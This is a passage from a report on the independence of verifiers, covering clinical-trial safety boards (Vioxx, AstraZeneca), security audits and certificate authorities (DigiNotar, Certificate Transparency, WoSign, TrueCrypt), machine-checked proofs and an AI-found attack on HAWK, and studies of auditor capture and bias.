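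The committee needs stopping rules because each additional look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the committee would declare success on any result that chance alone produces less than 5% of the time. With one look at the data, the risk of a false success is 5%. With five evenly spaced looks, it is about 14%. A stopping boundary corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each one brings the overall risk back to 5%.

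The committee uses these boundaries as guidance and may depart from them. For instance, it may let a trial continue after the results have crossed the boundary for success if a safety problem is emerging. It usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

Some researchers would blind the committee too, telling its members how groups A and B compare but not which group is taking the new drug. The FDA advises against this. A trend strong enough to justify stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm might not be strong enough if it is doing good, so members need to know which group is which. A fingerprint examiner, by comparison, doesn't need to know a suspect's criminal record to compare prints.

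### Why sponsors agree not to look

A sponsor has a selfish reason to avoid seeing its own interim results. Trials can last for years, and outside news may give the sponsor a good reason to change one partway through. For example, another company's results might suggest a better way to measure success. If the sponsor has already seen its interim results, nobody can tell whether it made the change for that reason or to rescue a failing drug, and that doubt damages the evidence it needs for approval.

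Sponsors who cannot see the results also find it harder to pressure the committee, since they do not know when there is an unwelcome result to suppress. But information can still leak. The trial software company Cytel, in *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments*, points out that committees often receive data on a drug's benefits only if they ask. A committee has most reason to ask when it is weighing benefits against a possible harm, so the sponsor can infer from the request that something may be wrong. Cytel proposes supplying the data every time.

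The sponsor still has a lot of control over the evidence. It chooses what the trial will compare and measure, and its own staff or contractors check how the trial sites collect the data. It can usually run a trial without a data monitoring committee, since the FDA requires one only for certain emergency research without patients' consent. When the FDA wants to speak to a committee during a trial, it asks the sponsor to arrange the conversation.

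### Money, competitors and opinions

In its 2006 guidance, the FDA conceded that data monitoring committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" of the trial's sponsor. In February 2024 it published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, which omits that admission and is stricter about who may serve.

| Possible conflict | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
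| Money from the sponsor, apart from committee pay | Members should "generally" have no ongoing financial relationship | Members should have no ongoing financial relationship |
| Money from a direct competitor | No separate recommendation against it | Members should have no ongoing financial relationship |
| Strong views on the treatment | Such people may "not be optimal" members | Such people are "usually not appropriate" members |

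A member who consults for the sponsor may be slow to see harm, while one who consults for a competitor may be quick to see it. Strong opinions can also bias members who have no financial tie. A doctor who has spent years arguing for a treatment may explain away an early warning, and one who has campaigned against it may mistake a chance result for a danger.

Drug companies objected that the stricter wording would leave too few people to choose from. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that the trade association PhRMA asked for flexibility because the number of committees was growing and qualified members were scarce. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug company, said experts in rare diseases were especially scarce and suggested that disclosing a conflict could sometimes be enough. The law firm Hogan Lovells also expects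 the rule on competitors to have broad effects in narrow fields of medicine.

The companies have an interest in looser rules, but the shortage is probably real. Long before the draft appeared, the statistician David DeMets, who had served on such committees for 30 years, said in NPR's *Q&A* (2006) that there were not enough experienced people for every trial to have one. He also said that demanding absolute separation from sponsors could lower the quality of the members. The FDA now estimates that about 1,480 trials under its supervision have committees. At the minimum of three members each, that makes 4,440 seats, although one person can fill several.

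A shortage of experts is a good reason to allow exceptions for particular people, with the reasons on record, but a weaker reason to relax the rule for common diseases, where sponsors have more experts to choose from. Disclosure lets others discount a conflicted member's opinion, but it does not make that opinion more reliable, and it does little for patients in the trial unless somebody tells them about the conflict.

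The draft does not appear to be final as of late 2026. The FDA's website lists the 2006 version as the final guidance. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, published by Advarra, a company that provides services to trial sponsors, describes the draft as neither final nor in effect. Both versions are recommendations, not legal requirements, so finalising the draft would not in itself ban anyone from a committee.

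### The Vioxx trial

Regulators approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach and gut than an older drug, naproxen. The trial included 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious gut injuries. But about 0.5% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports.

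The trial's five-member safety board saw the gap in heart problems grow and let the trial continue. It later said it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing the problems, naproxen was preventing them, or both. No patients were taking a placebo, so the trial could not separate these explanations. Curt Furberg, one of several outside experts who thought in retrospect that the trial should have stopped early, replied that there was no good evidence of naproxen protecting the heart.

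In June 2006 the American broadcaster NPR reported on the board's ties to Merck. The blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR Trial* (2006) quotes the main findings at length. When Merck appointed the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt to chair the board in 1999, he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had given no talks for Merck while on the board, then found in his records that he had given some in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee attended all the board's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.

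At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, the company offered to analyse the cases reported up to a month before the trial's end, and he agreed. Soon afterwards, while some patients in the trial were still taking their drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day.

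Weinblatt said he had always used his independent medical judgement and that the board had finished its work before he took the contract. But under FDA guidance published three months before NPR's report, a committee's duty to monitor a trial generally lasts until the planned end of follow-up. Even if Weinblatt was not thinking about future work when he made his decisions, the timing of the contract gave outsiders a reason to doubt them.

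The *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the trial left out three of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group because of the cut-off date. If the two groups were about equal in size, the heart attack rate in the Vioxx group was roughly 0.5% with all 20 included and roughly 0.4% without the three. The omission made Vioxx look safer, but readers could still see that the Vioxx group had the higher rate.

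Accounts differ on who chose the date. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, told Pharm Exec that the board set it, but NPR reported that Merck proposed it and Weinblatt accepted. Both could be partly right. If NPR's account is correct, Merck influenced which evidence readers saw without having to change the board's opinion of it.

Many of the people who have since judged the case were paid by one side. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, who wrote *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), had all been consultants to lawyers suing Merck. Ted Mayer, who defended the board in a reply, was a lawyer for Merck. He also pointed out that the company had presented the missing heart attacks at a public FDA hearing in February 2001. Merck's directors spent about $21 million on a review that largely cleared the company's top managers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study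 Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

This doesn't prove that the board's ties to Merck changed its decision, because an unconnected board might also have found the evidence ambiguous. In 2004 the safety panel of another Vioxx trial stopped that trial over heart risks. It compared Vioxx with a placebo, so nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen. There may have been good reasons not to give arthritis patients a placebo in VIGOR, but comparing Vioxx with naproxen limited what even a fully independent board could have concluded.

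The board's expertise may have mattered too. Mayer described its members as rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, and called this a fitting mix for a study of gut injuries. He mentioned no cardiologist, though the hardest question the board faced was about the heart.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a large, mainly American trial. The figure came from an interim analysis of 32,449 participants and 141 cases, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. As IFLScience reported, the company also said in the announcement that the trial's safety board had found no safety concerns, so it was relying partly on the board's credibility.

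Late that evening the board told AstraZeneca and two US government bodies that the company might have used outdated information. One of those bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), made the objection public shortly after midnight. The National Institutes of Health's *NIAID Statement on AstraZeneca Vaccine* (2021) said the announcement might have given an incomplete view of the vaccine's efficacy and urged the company to review the data with the board. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reported that the board's letter, which *The New York Times* obtained, put efficacy at about 69% to 74%.

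HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021) reports AstraZeneca's reply that it had planned the interim analysis in advance, with a data cut-off of February 17, and that a preliminary look at the fuller results was consistent with the interim analysis. The company agreed to give the board its latest data. The dispute was about the size of the benefit, not whether there was one. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, still thought the vaccine was probably very good.

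The company's defence shows a limit of fixing rules in advance. Choosing a cut-off date before seeing the results prevents a sponsor from picking the most flattering one, but it does not justify publishing only the earlier result once newer data point to a lower figure. The board could raise that objection only because it had seen the newer data.

The board could also take its objection directly to a government institute that was willing to publish it. Under the FDA's guidance, a committee normally reports to the sponsor, which passes the committee's recommendations on to regulators where necessary. The cut-off date in VIGOR had also left out unfavourable data, but the journal did not publish a formal expression of concern about it until five years after the article.

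### What makes a sponsor-paid committee credible

DeMets thought committees were generally doing a good job, although as a long-serving member he was partly judging his own work. VIGOR and the AstraZeneca dispute are well known because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often sponsors pressure or overrule their committees. These cases are more useful for judging which safeguards would have helped.

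Keeping the comparative results from the sponsor is probably the most important safeguard, because it works even when board members would like to please the company. It also suits the sponsor, which needs a credible trial to win approval. But it depends on keeping the sponsor's staff out of the closed sessions. Merck's lawyers denied that the company's employee had stifled the VIGOR board's discussions, but an outsider had no way to check. The FDA now recommends that if sponsors send someone to a closed session, the members should be able to meet alone.

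Stopping rules protect a monitoring board from pressure by setting in advance what evidence would be enough to stop a trial. They are most useful for the outcomes the trial was designed to measure. Heart attacks were an unexpected finding in VIGOR, so the board had to rely on its judgement. Ties to a sponsor can do the most harm in such cases.

Committee members who earn their living elsewhere have less to fear from displeasing a sponsor. A hospital doctor who loses a committee seat still has a job, while a rating agency would lose most of its income if issuers stopped hiring it. But Weinblatt worked at a Boston hospital and still took paid work from Merck, so outside employment is a weak safeguard unless members also give up such contracts during the trial and for some time afterward.

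Committee members have a reason to be careful because the FDA may later examine their minutes and data, much as back-checks gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to be careful. But this later review is a slow way to protect patients. Merck submitted VIGOR's results to the FDA in June 2000, Vioxx's label gained a warning about heart risks in April 2002, and Merck sold the drug until September 2004. If a committee could take an urgent concern directly to a regulator, it would not have to wait for the trial to end or for the sponsor to pass the concern on.

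## Who sets the scope and decides on publication: software security audits

The safety board in the Vioxx trial saw the results, but it could not add a placebo group or publish its own warning. Software security auditors often work under similar limits, because the client usually decides which systems they examine and who reads their findings. An auditor can answer the agreed questions honestly and well and still leave the client's customers with a false impression.

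### Four kinds of security check

In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a company's practices with a written standard. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in. In a source-code audit, they read the program itself and look for mistakes. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to anyone who finds a flaw. Terms vary from contract to contract, but the usual arrangements are these:

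| Check | Who sets the scope | What the verifier sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | A standards body writes the criteria, and the client picks the standard and the systems | Policies, records and staff | The client, often through a certificate or a one-page statement |
| Penetration test | The client | Whatever the testers can reach, plus any details the client supplies | The client |
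| Source-code audit | Whoever commissions it | The program's code | Whoever commissions it |
| Bug bounty | The company, which lists the eligible systems | What any outsider can reach | The company, through the programme's terms |

A customer who hears only that a product "passed a security audit" does not know which of these took place. The Dutch company DigiNotar had been through the first two.

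### What DigiNotar did

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Before a browser sends a password to Google, it needs evidence that the machine receiving it belongs to Google. The authority provides this evidence by signing a digital certificate that links a web address to an encryption key. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature comes from an authority on its built-in list.

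About 600 authorities were on such lists in 2011, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A browser would accept a certificate from any of them for any website, so Google's users depended on the security of companies that Google had never hired. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government websites and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones.

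DigiNotar verified other people's identities, but it was the claimant when it said that its own systems were secure. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) audited it every year against a European standard for certificate authorities, and the latest audit certificate dated from November 2010. A separate security firm regularly ran penetration tests. In an earlier report, PwC had found that DigiNotar "maintained effective controls" to protect the integrity of its keys and certificates.

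### The intrusion

The security company Fox-IT later reconstructed the attack for DigiNotar and the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes how an intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, 2011. By July 1 they had tunnelled through the office network to the servers that signed certificates, and on July 10 they succeeded in issuing a false certificate.

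DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on July 19, after staff repaired a routine automatic test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates in circulation with the office records and found some that nobody had ordered. Staff revoked 128 false certificates at once and about 200 more over the next eight days. On July 28 they learned that somebody in Iran had been checking whether one of the false certificates was valid. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem, and they had not told the browser makers or the public.

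They had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which an attacker used in August to impersonate Google and intercept people's traffic. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had encountered the false certificate, 95% of them in Iran. Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid, but the server had no record of it and, under the normal rules, responded "good" (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*).

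On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran posted about a browser warning on a Google help forum. Chrome did an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites and had rejected the one this user received. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on September 3, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs.

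### How an honest auditor can pass an insecure company

DigiNotar's weaknesses were basic. Prins reports that a single username and password gave access to every signing server, and that the password was easy to guess by brute force. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. Yet the signing servers were in a room with very strong physical protection, including shielding against electronic eavesdropping, which would have impressed anyone who inspected it.

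In the Mozilla mailing list thread *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, Schultze (2011) asked how PwC had come to approve a company like DigiNotar. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, suggested three possible explanations: the criteria could have allowed a company with major weaknesses to pass, DigiNotar could have hidden things from the auditors, or PwC could have done the job badly.

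The Dutch interior ministry's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2012), a letter to parliament, reports that a study for the government concluded that audits needed to pay more attention to the actual computer systems, alongside companies' management systems. An auditor of a management system checks whether the company has a password policy and somebody responsible for enforcing it, while an auditor of the computers tests whether the password can be guessed. DigiNotar's website had advertised that its "management system" for issuing certificates complied with the standard.

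But the criteria did cover the weaknesses. A contributor to Computable (2011), a Dutch trade magazine, compared Fox-IT's five main findings with the standard and argued that a yearly audit should have caught them all. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, also held in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that DigiNotar had broken the standard's rules on limiting access and separating roles. The most likely explanation is therefore that the standard required good security and the auditors did not test deeply enough to see whether it existed. Outsiders cannot rule out the other two explanations, because the public saw a certificate but not PwC's working papers.

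An auditor's skill cannot make up for a scope that is too narrow. If every insecure company has one serious flaw, equally likely to be in any of ten systems, and the audit covers six of them, even an auditor who never makes a mistake will pass 40% of the insecure companies. For a reader who starts at even odds, approval raises the probability that a company is secure to 71% (100 of every 140 approved companies). Approval from the careful but fallible verifier in the earlier arithmetic raised it to 83%, and the perfect auditor would have to cover eight systems to match that.

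Customers also tend to misread what an auditor has concluded. In the talk *What's Wrong with the Ecosystem*, Google engineer Sleevi compares the two main audit schemes for certificate authorities. Under WebTrust, which North American accountants developed, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the managers' description of their own practices is fair. In the weaker form of a WebTrust audit, the auditor checks that controls exist on a given day but not that they work. Under the European scheme, the auditor certifies that a system meets set requirements, and may do so while the company still has up to 90 days to fix known failings. Sleevi thinks that both schemes grew out of efforts to limit legal liability, and that it is a misuse of an audit to treat it as proof that an authority is trustworthy.

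Whoever writes the criteria for an audit decides whom it protects. Grigg (2008) points out in *An Open Audit of an Open Certification Authority* that WebTrust's criteria let an authority require relying parties to indemnify it, which leaves users with the losses. Authorities commonly also limited their own liability to zero. Grigg was auditing a volunteer-run authority against rival criteria written by David Ross, a quality engineer. Those criteria required the authority to state the risks to ordinary users and the liability it would accept. Grigg had a stake in the comparison, and his audit was still unfinished in its third year, but the difference in wording is clear from the two sets of criteria.

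After DigiNotar's collapse, its bankruptcy trustee tried to use the audits as a defence, arguing that the auditors had never objected to putting all the signing servers in one domain or to the lack of central logging. OPTA answered that an auditor's silence about a measure does not show that the measure meets the standard. The trustee also objected that Fox-IT was not independent, because DigiNotar had hired it. OPTA saw no sign of bias, and added that dependence on DigiNotar could at most have made Fox-IT's report too favourable to the company.

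The government, which had relied heavily on the audit reports, changed the rules. Auditors would have to state which requirements they had tested and the result of each test, instead of reporting only the failures. Authorities serving the government would need a penetration test every year and an automatic scan every month. OPTA would make its own visits. The minister decided against having the government take over the audits completely, fearing that this would drain scarce expertise from Dutch companies.

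### Relying parties that can withdraw trust

Most people who relied on a verifier in the earlier cases could do little about a bad one. Jurors, for example, cannot dismiss a fingerprint laboratory. Browser makers have more power because they can remove a certificate authority from their lists of trusted authorities, which makes its certificates nearly useless.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons for permanently removing DigiNotar from Firefox. The company had found false certificates six weeks earlier, including some for Mozilla's own website, and had not told Mozilla. Nobody knew how many existed, and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year another certificate authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates after an attack, but it had reported them immediately, and Mozilla let it stay. Other authorities could see from the two cases that hiding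 a break-in was riskier than reporting it.

The penalty also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Mozilla initially exempted DigiNotar's government certificates at the Dutch government's request, but removed them too when officials withdrew their assurance that the certificates were safe. Dutch notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their certificates until they had replacements, and lost. Removing a larger authority would have been far more disruptive. ENISA notes that Comodo had about a quarter of the world market and might be too large to fail. Comodo's candour may have saved it, but its size would have made removal difficult anyway.

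Some people on the Mozilla mailing list wanted a penalty for the auditor as well. Lucas Adamski proposed refusing an audit firm's reports for six months after one of its clients suffered a break-in, for twelve months after a second client did, and permanently after a third. Such a rule would punish auditors for bad luck as well as bad work, since even a well-audited company can suffer a break-in. It might also leave too few auditors. The firms accredited for this work in the Netherlands were PwC and KPMG, according to a document from the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

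Mozilla imposed a penalty of this kind in 2016. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated certificates to get around a deadline for retiring an outdated security method, and had bought another authority, StartCom, without disclosing it. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both. It also said it would no longer accept audits by the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, which had audited WoSign and missed problems that Mozilla thought it should have caught.

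WoSign had chosen and paid its auditor, as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. But a certificate authority that wants its certificates to work in Firefox has little use for an audit that Mozilla won't accept, so the auditor now had a reason to satisfy Mozilla as well as its client. Mozilla could create this incentive without an oversight body for auditors, but it had to find out that the audits were poor. It could do so because much of the evidence about WoSign's certificates was available to outsiders.

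### Certificate Transparency

After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed a system called Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in public logs. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to one or more logs, which various organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a set time, typically a day.
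3. The website presents the timestamps along with its certificate. Chrome, Safari and Firefox now reject most public certificates that come without them.
4. Anyone can search the logs. A website's owner, or a monitoring service, looks for certificates that the owner did not request.

A log's operator might be tempted to delete an embarrassing entry, so the log is designed to make deletions detectable. A computer turns each certificate into a short code called a hash, which changes completely if the certificate changes at all. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash represents the whole log. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker combines these with the certificate's own hash to see whether they produce the log's published hash. Each level halves the number of hashes, so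 a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

If browsers had required this in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate for it to work. Google could have found it within about a day of its issue on July 10, instead of seven weeks later.

In 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that the security company Symantec had issued without permission. Symantec investigated itself and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google's staff then found more after a few minutes of searching. Symantec looked again and reported another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. Google had interests of its own, but nobody had to trust it as a verifier, because anyone could search the same logs.

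Readers don't need to trust whoever checks a claim if the evidence is public and the check is mechanical enough for a stranger to repeat with the same result. The checker's affiliations and hopes then hardly matter, because the next person to run the check would expose a false report. Anyone can confirm in this way that a certificate is in a public certificate log, but only the website's owner knows whether they asked for it, and an owner who never looks gets little protection. The logs also don't show whether a certificate authority's servers are secure. A dishonest log operator could show different versions of a log to different people, who would notice only if they compared the totals.

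### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proof extends the idea from lists of certificates to the behaviour of software. Someone makes a precise claim about a program, such as that no input can make it read memory it should not, and writes a proof of the claim in a formal language. A small program then checks every step. It does not matter whether the proof's writer is biased, careless or an AI model, because a wrong step will fail the check.

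Until recently such proofs took too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

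The proof does not rule out crashes on larger inputs or in programs that do several things at once. It also does not rule out other kinds of flaw, such as code that runs without crashing but sends a password to the wrong person. Claude patched bugs in some libraries before proving the properties, so those proofs do not cover unpatched copies. A user also has to trust the checking program, the hardware, and the translation of the code into the formal language.

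Somebody still has to set the scope by choosing which statement to prove. A company could truthfully advertise that its software came with a machine-checked proof even if the proof covered only an unimportant property. Relying parties no longer need to trust the verifier's judgement of the proof, but they need somebody who can read the statement and judge whether it matters to them. That person should be independent for the same reasons as any other verifier.

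### Open contests and HAWK

Cryptographers usually cannot prove outright that a method of encryption or signing is secure. Instead, they publish the design, invite everyone to attack it, and gain confidence as attacks fail. In most of the respects this report considers, this process is about as independent as verification gets. The designers do not choose the attackers and cannot restrict what they examine or stop them from publishing.

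HAWK, a digital signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed, was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review before Anthropic published an attack on July 28, 2026, that effectively halves its key strength. The company says in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

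The reviewers' independence did not make up for the attacks they failed to think of. Their failure to break HAWK was evidence only about the kinds of attack they had tried, and experts with similar training may try similar attacks. Adding more reviewers with that training might have helped no more than adding more AI judges that make the same mistakes.

Other experts can check whether a published attack works, whoever found it, but they have no comparable way to check the claim that no attack exists. Because the contest was open, however, a newcomer with a new method could take part without the designers' permission, and the weakness came to light before anybody depended on HAWK.

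### Who decides what the public reads

When an outsider finds a flaw in a company's software, publishing it immediately helps attackers, but telling only the company lets it do nothing. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and sets a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for serious flaws, generally gives a company 90 days to fix one. If the company meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days instead of 90.

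A deadline lets the claimant delay bad news but not suppress it. Companies sometimes complain that a complicated repair takes longer than 90 days, and the team allows short extensions. But without a deadline, the party that publication would embarrass most controls the timing. DigiNotar took about six weeks to disclose a problem that attackers were already exploiting, and would probably have taken longer without the Gmail user's public warning.

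Hired testers rarely have this power. A penetration tester's contract normally makes the report the client's confidential property, and private bug bounties often require participants to keep quiet. Publication terms in AI evaluation contracts raise the same problem. Some software companies have also tried to restrict what their customers publish. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, forbade customers to publish reviews without its consent until a New York court stopped it in 2003. A tester who signs a confidentiality agreement in return for access is in a weaker position than those customers.

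Confidential reports are also hard to compare. In March 2026 an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of fabricating evidence and sending clients to auditors who approved anything. The group also alleged that 493 of 494 leaked audit reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve denies the accusations. It replied that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly ready-made evidence was standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

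The allegations remain unproven, and similar wording would not by itself show that the auditors had skipped their tests. But a customer who received one of these reports in confidence could not know that hundreds of others resembled it. The reports could be compared only because somebody leaked the material. Routine publication, even with sensitive details removed, would have let customers ask about the resemblance much earlier.

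Outsiders can sometimes pay for an audit and keep control of the results. TrueCrypt, a popular free program for encrypting disks, had anonymous developers, so users wondered whether it contained a deliberate back door. In 2013 the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security researcher Kenneth White raised money from the public for an independent audit. The organisers chose the auditors and the scope, and published the results in two parts in 2014 and 2015. The auditors found several flaws but no evidence of a back door.

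The developers did not influence the audit, but the auditors still missed flaws. In September 2015 James Forshaw of Project Zero found two more in TrueCrypt's Windows driver, which the first part of the audit had covered. One of them could give an ordinary user full control of the computer. TrueCrypt's developers had abandoned the program the year before. Because its code was public, the developers of VeraCrypt, a successor built on that code, were able to fix both flaws.

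## How verifiers are captured without bribes

Most verifiers know the people they check. They may see them every year, belong to the same profession and later work for them. Such ties can lead to capture, in which a verifier's reports come to serve the party it checks, intentionally or not. TrueCrypt's auditors, by contrast, could hardly have befriended its developers or hoped for jobs with them, because the developers were anonymous.

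### Telling capture from fraud, error and agreement

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. The fire alone does not show what went wrong with the audit. The auditors could have taken a bribe, overlooked the exits, or grown too used to the managers' explanations to question them. The managers could also have unlocked the exits for the visit.

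Fraud means reporting something that the verifier does not believe. An error is an honest mistake that would have been just as likely with any other claimant. In capture, the mistakes favour the claimant because of its relationship with the verifier, who may not realise it. A verifier can also agree with a claimant for years because the claimant keeps being right, so a long run of approvals does not prove capture. Each explanation predicts different evidence:

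| Explanation | Verdicts on claimants with and without ties | Verifier's private opinion | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | More favourable where the verifier gains | Differs from the report | Worse than the report implied |
| Unconscious capture | More favourable where there are ties | Matches the report | Worse than the report implied |
| Error | Equally unreliable for both | Matches the report | Surprising whether or not there are ties |
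| Justified agreement | The same when the merits are the same | Matches the report | As the report implied |

Comparing verdicts is usually the most practical test, since researchers can do it without knowing the verifiers' motives or waiting for a disaster. In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

### Careers

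An analyst who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it, whatever the analyst's current employer wants. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for firms they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings to account for any real improvement in the firms' finances.

The credit analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. The researchers found no evidence that the same analysts inflated other firms' ratings, so general leniency does not explain the result. The hiring firms' merits do not explain it either, because market measures of their credit quality indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

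But the hope of a better job can also make an analyst more careful. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, linked analysts' careers to the ratings they gave to securitized debt. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate as their chance of being hired rose. According to the economics publication ProMarket, however, Kempf also found that analysts began to do worse at rating their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's.

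The two studies can be reconciled, because the prospect of working somewhere in the industry rewards analysts for skill, while the prospect of a job with a particular client damages their judgement of that client. A lifetime ban on joining the industry would therefore remove a useful incentive along with a harmful one. A more precise rule would take analysts off a client's account as soon as they discuss a job there, and require the agency to recheck their recent ratings of that client. The Dodd-Frank Act already requires American rating agencies to carry out such reviews and to disclose when analysts move to firms they helped rate.

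### Familiarity

A verifier that returns to the same place every year learns where to look, but may stop looking elsewhere. Short and colleagues examined nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers, all by one large auditing firm. Multinational companies use these audits to check whether their supplier factories follow labour standards, such as bans on child labour.

Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Having a team member who had audited the same factory before reduced the number by about 4%, to 6.2. The researchers compared each factory with itself. They also adjusted for how many audits it had already had, since a factory's second audit found nearly one violation fewer than its first, presumably because managers had fixed some problems or learned to hide them. The auditing firm assigned staff by language and availability, so factories probably had little chance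 to request a lenient auditor.

The 4% effect is small, and it may not come from friendship. Returning auditors might concentrate on the problems they found last time and miss new ones, or they might know a factory well enough to avoid false alarms. The study counted reported violations and had no independent measure of the true number. By comparison, auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, so two extra courses might roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor.

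### Bias that the verifier cannot see

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts follow the accounting rules. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the gradual process by which an honest auditor can end up defending false accounts. In the first year, the auditor lets through a practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the client goes slightly further, and an objection would cast doubt on the earlier approval. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done. At each step, the auditor avoids an immediate quarrel with the client by staying quiet and risks exposure only later, if at all.

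This sequence is a hypothesis, but experiments support the idea that working for someone biases an auditor's judgement. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm judged five cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The participants had reason to be on guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after an auditing scandal.

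That experiment could not show whether the auditors believed their own answers. In a second experiment, members of the public acted as buyers and sellers of an invented company, each with an agent to advise on its value. The agents then gave the researchers a private valuation, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. These private valuations did not differ significantly between agents who earned a flat fee and those who earned a share of the result.

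The agents had some idea that they were biased but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million, but the actual gap between the two groups was nearly $8 million. An auditor who sincerely tries to correct for a client's influence may therefore correct for only a small part of it.

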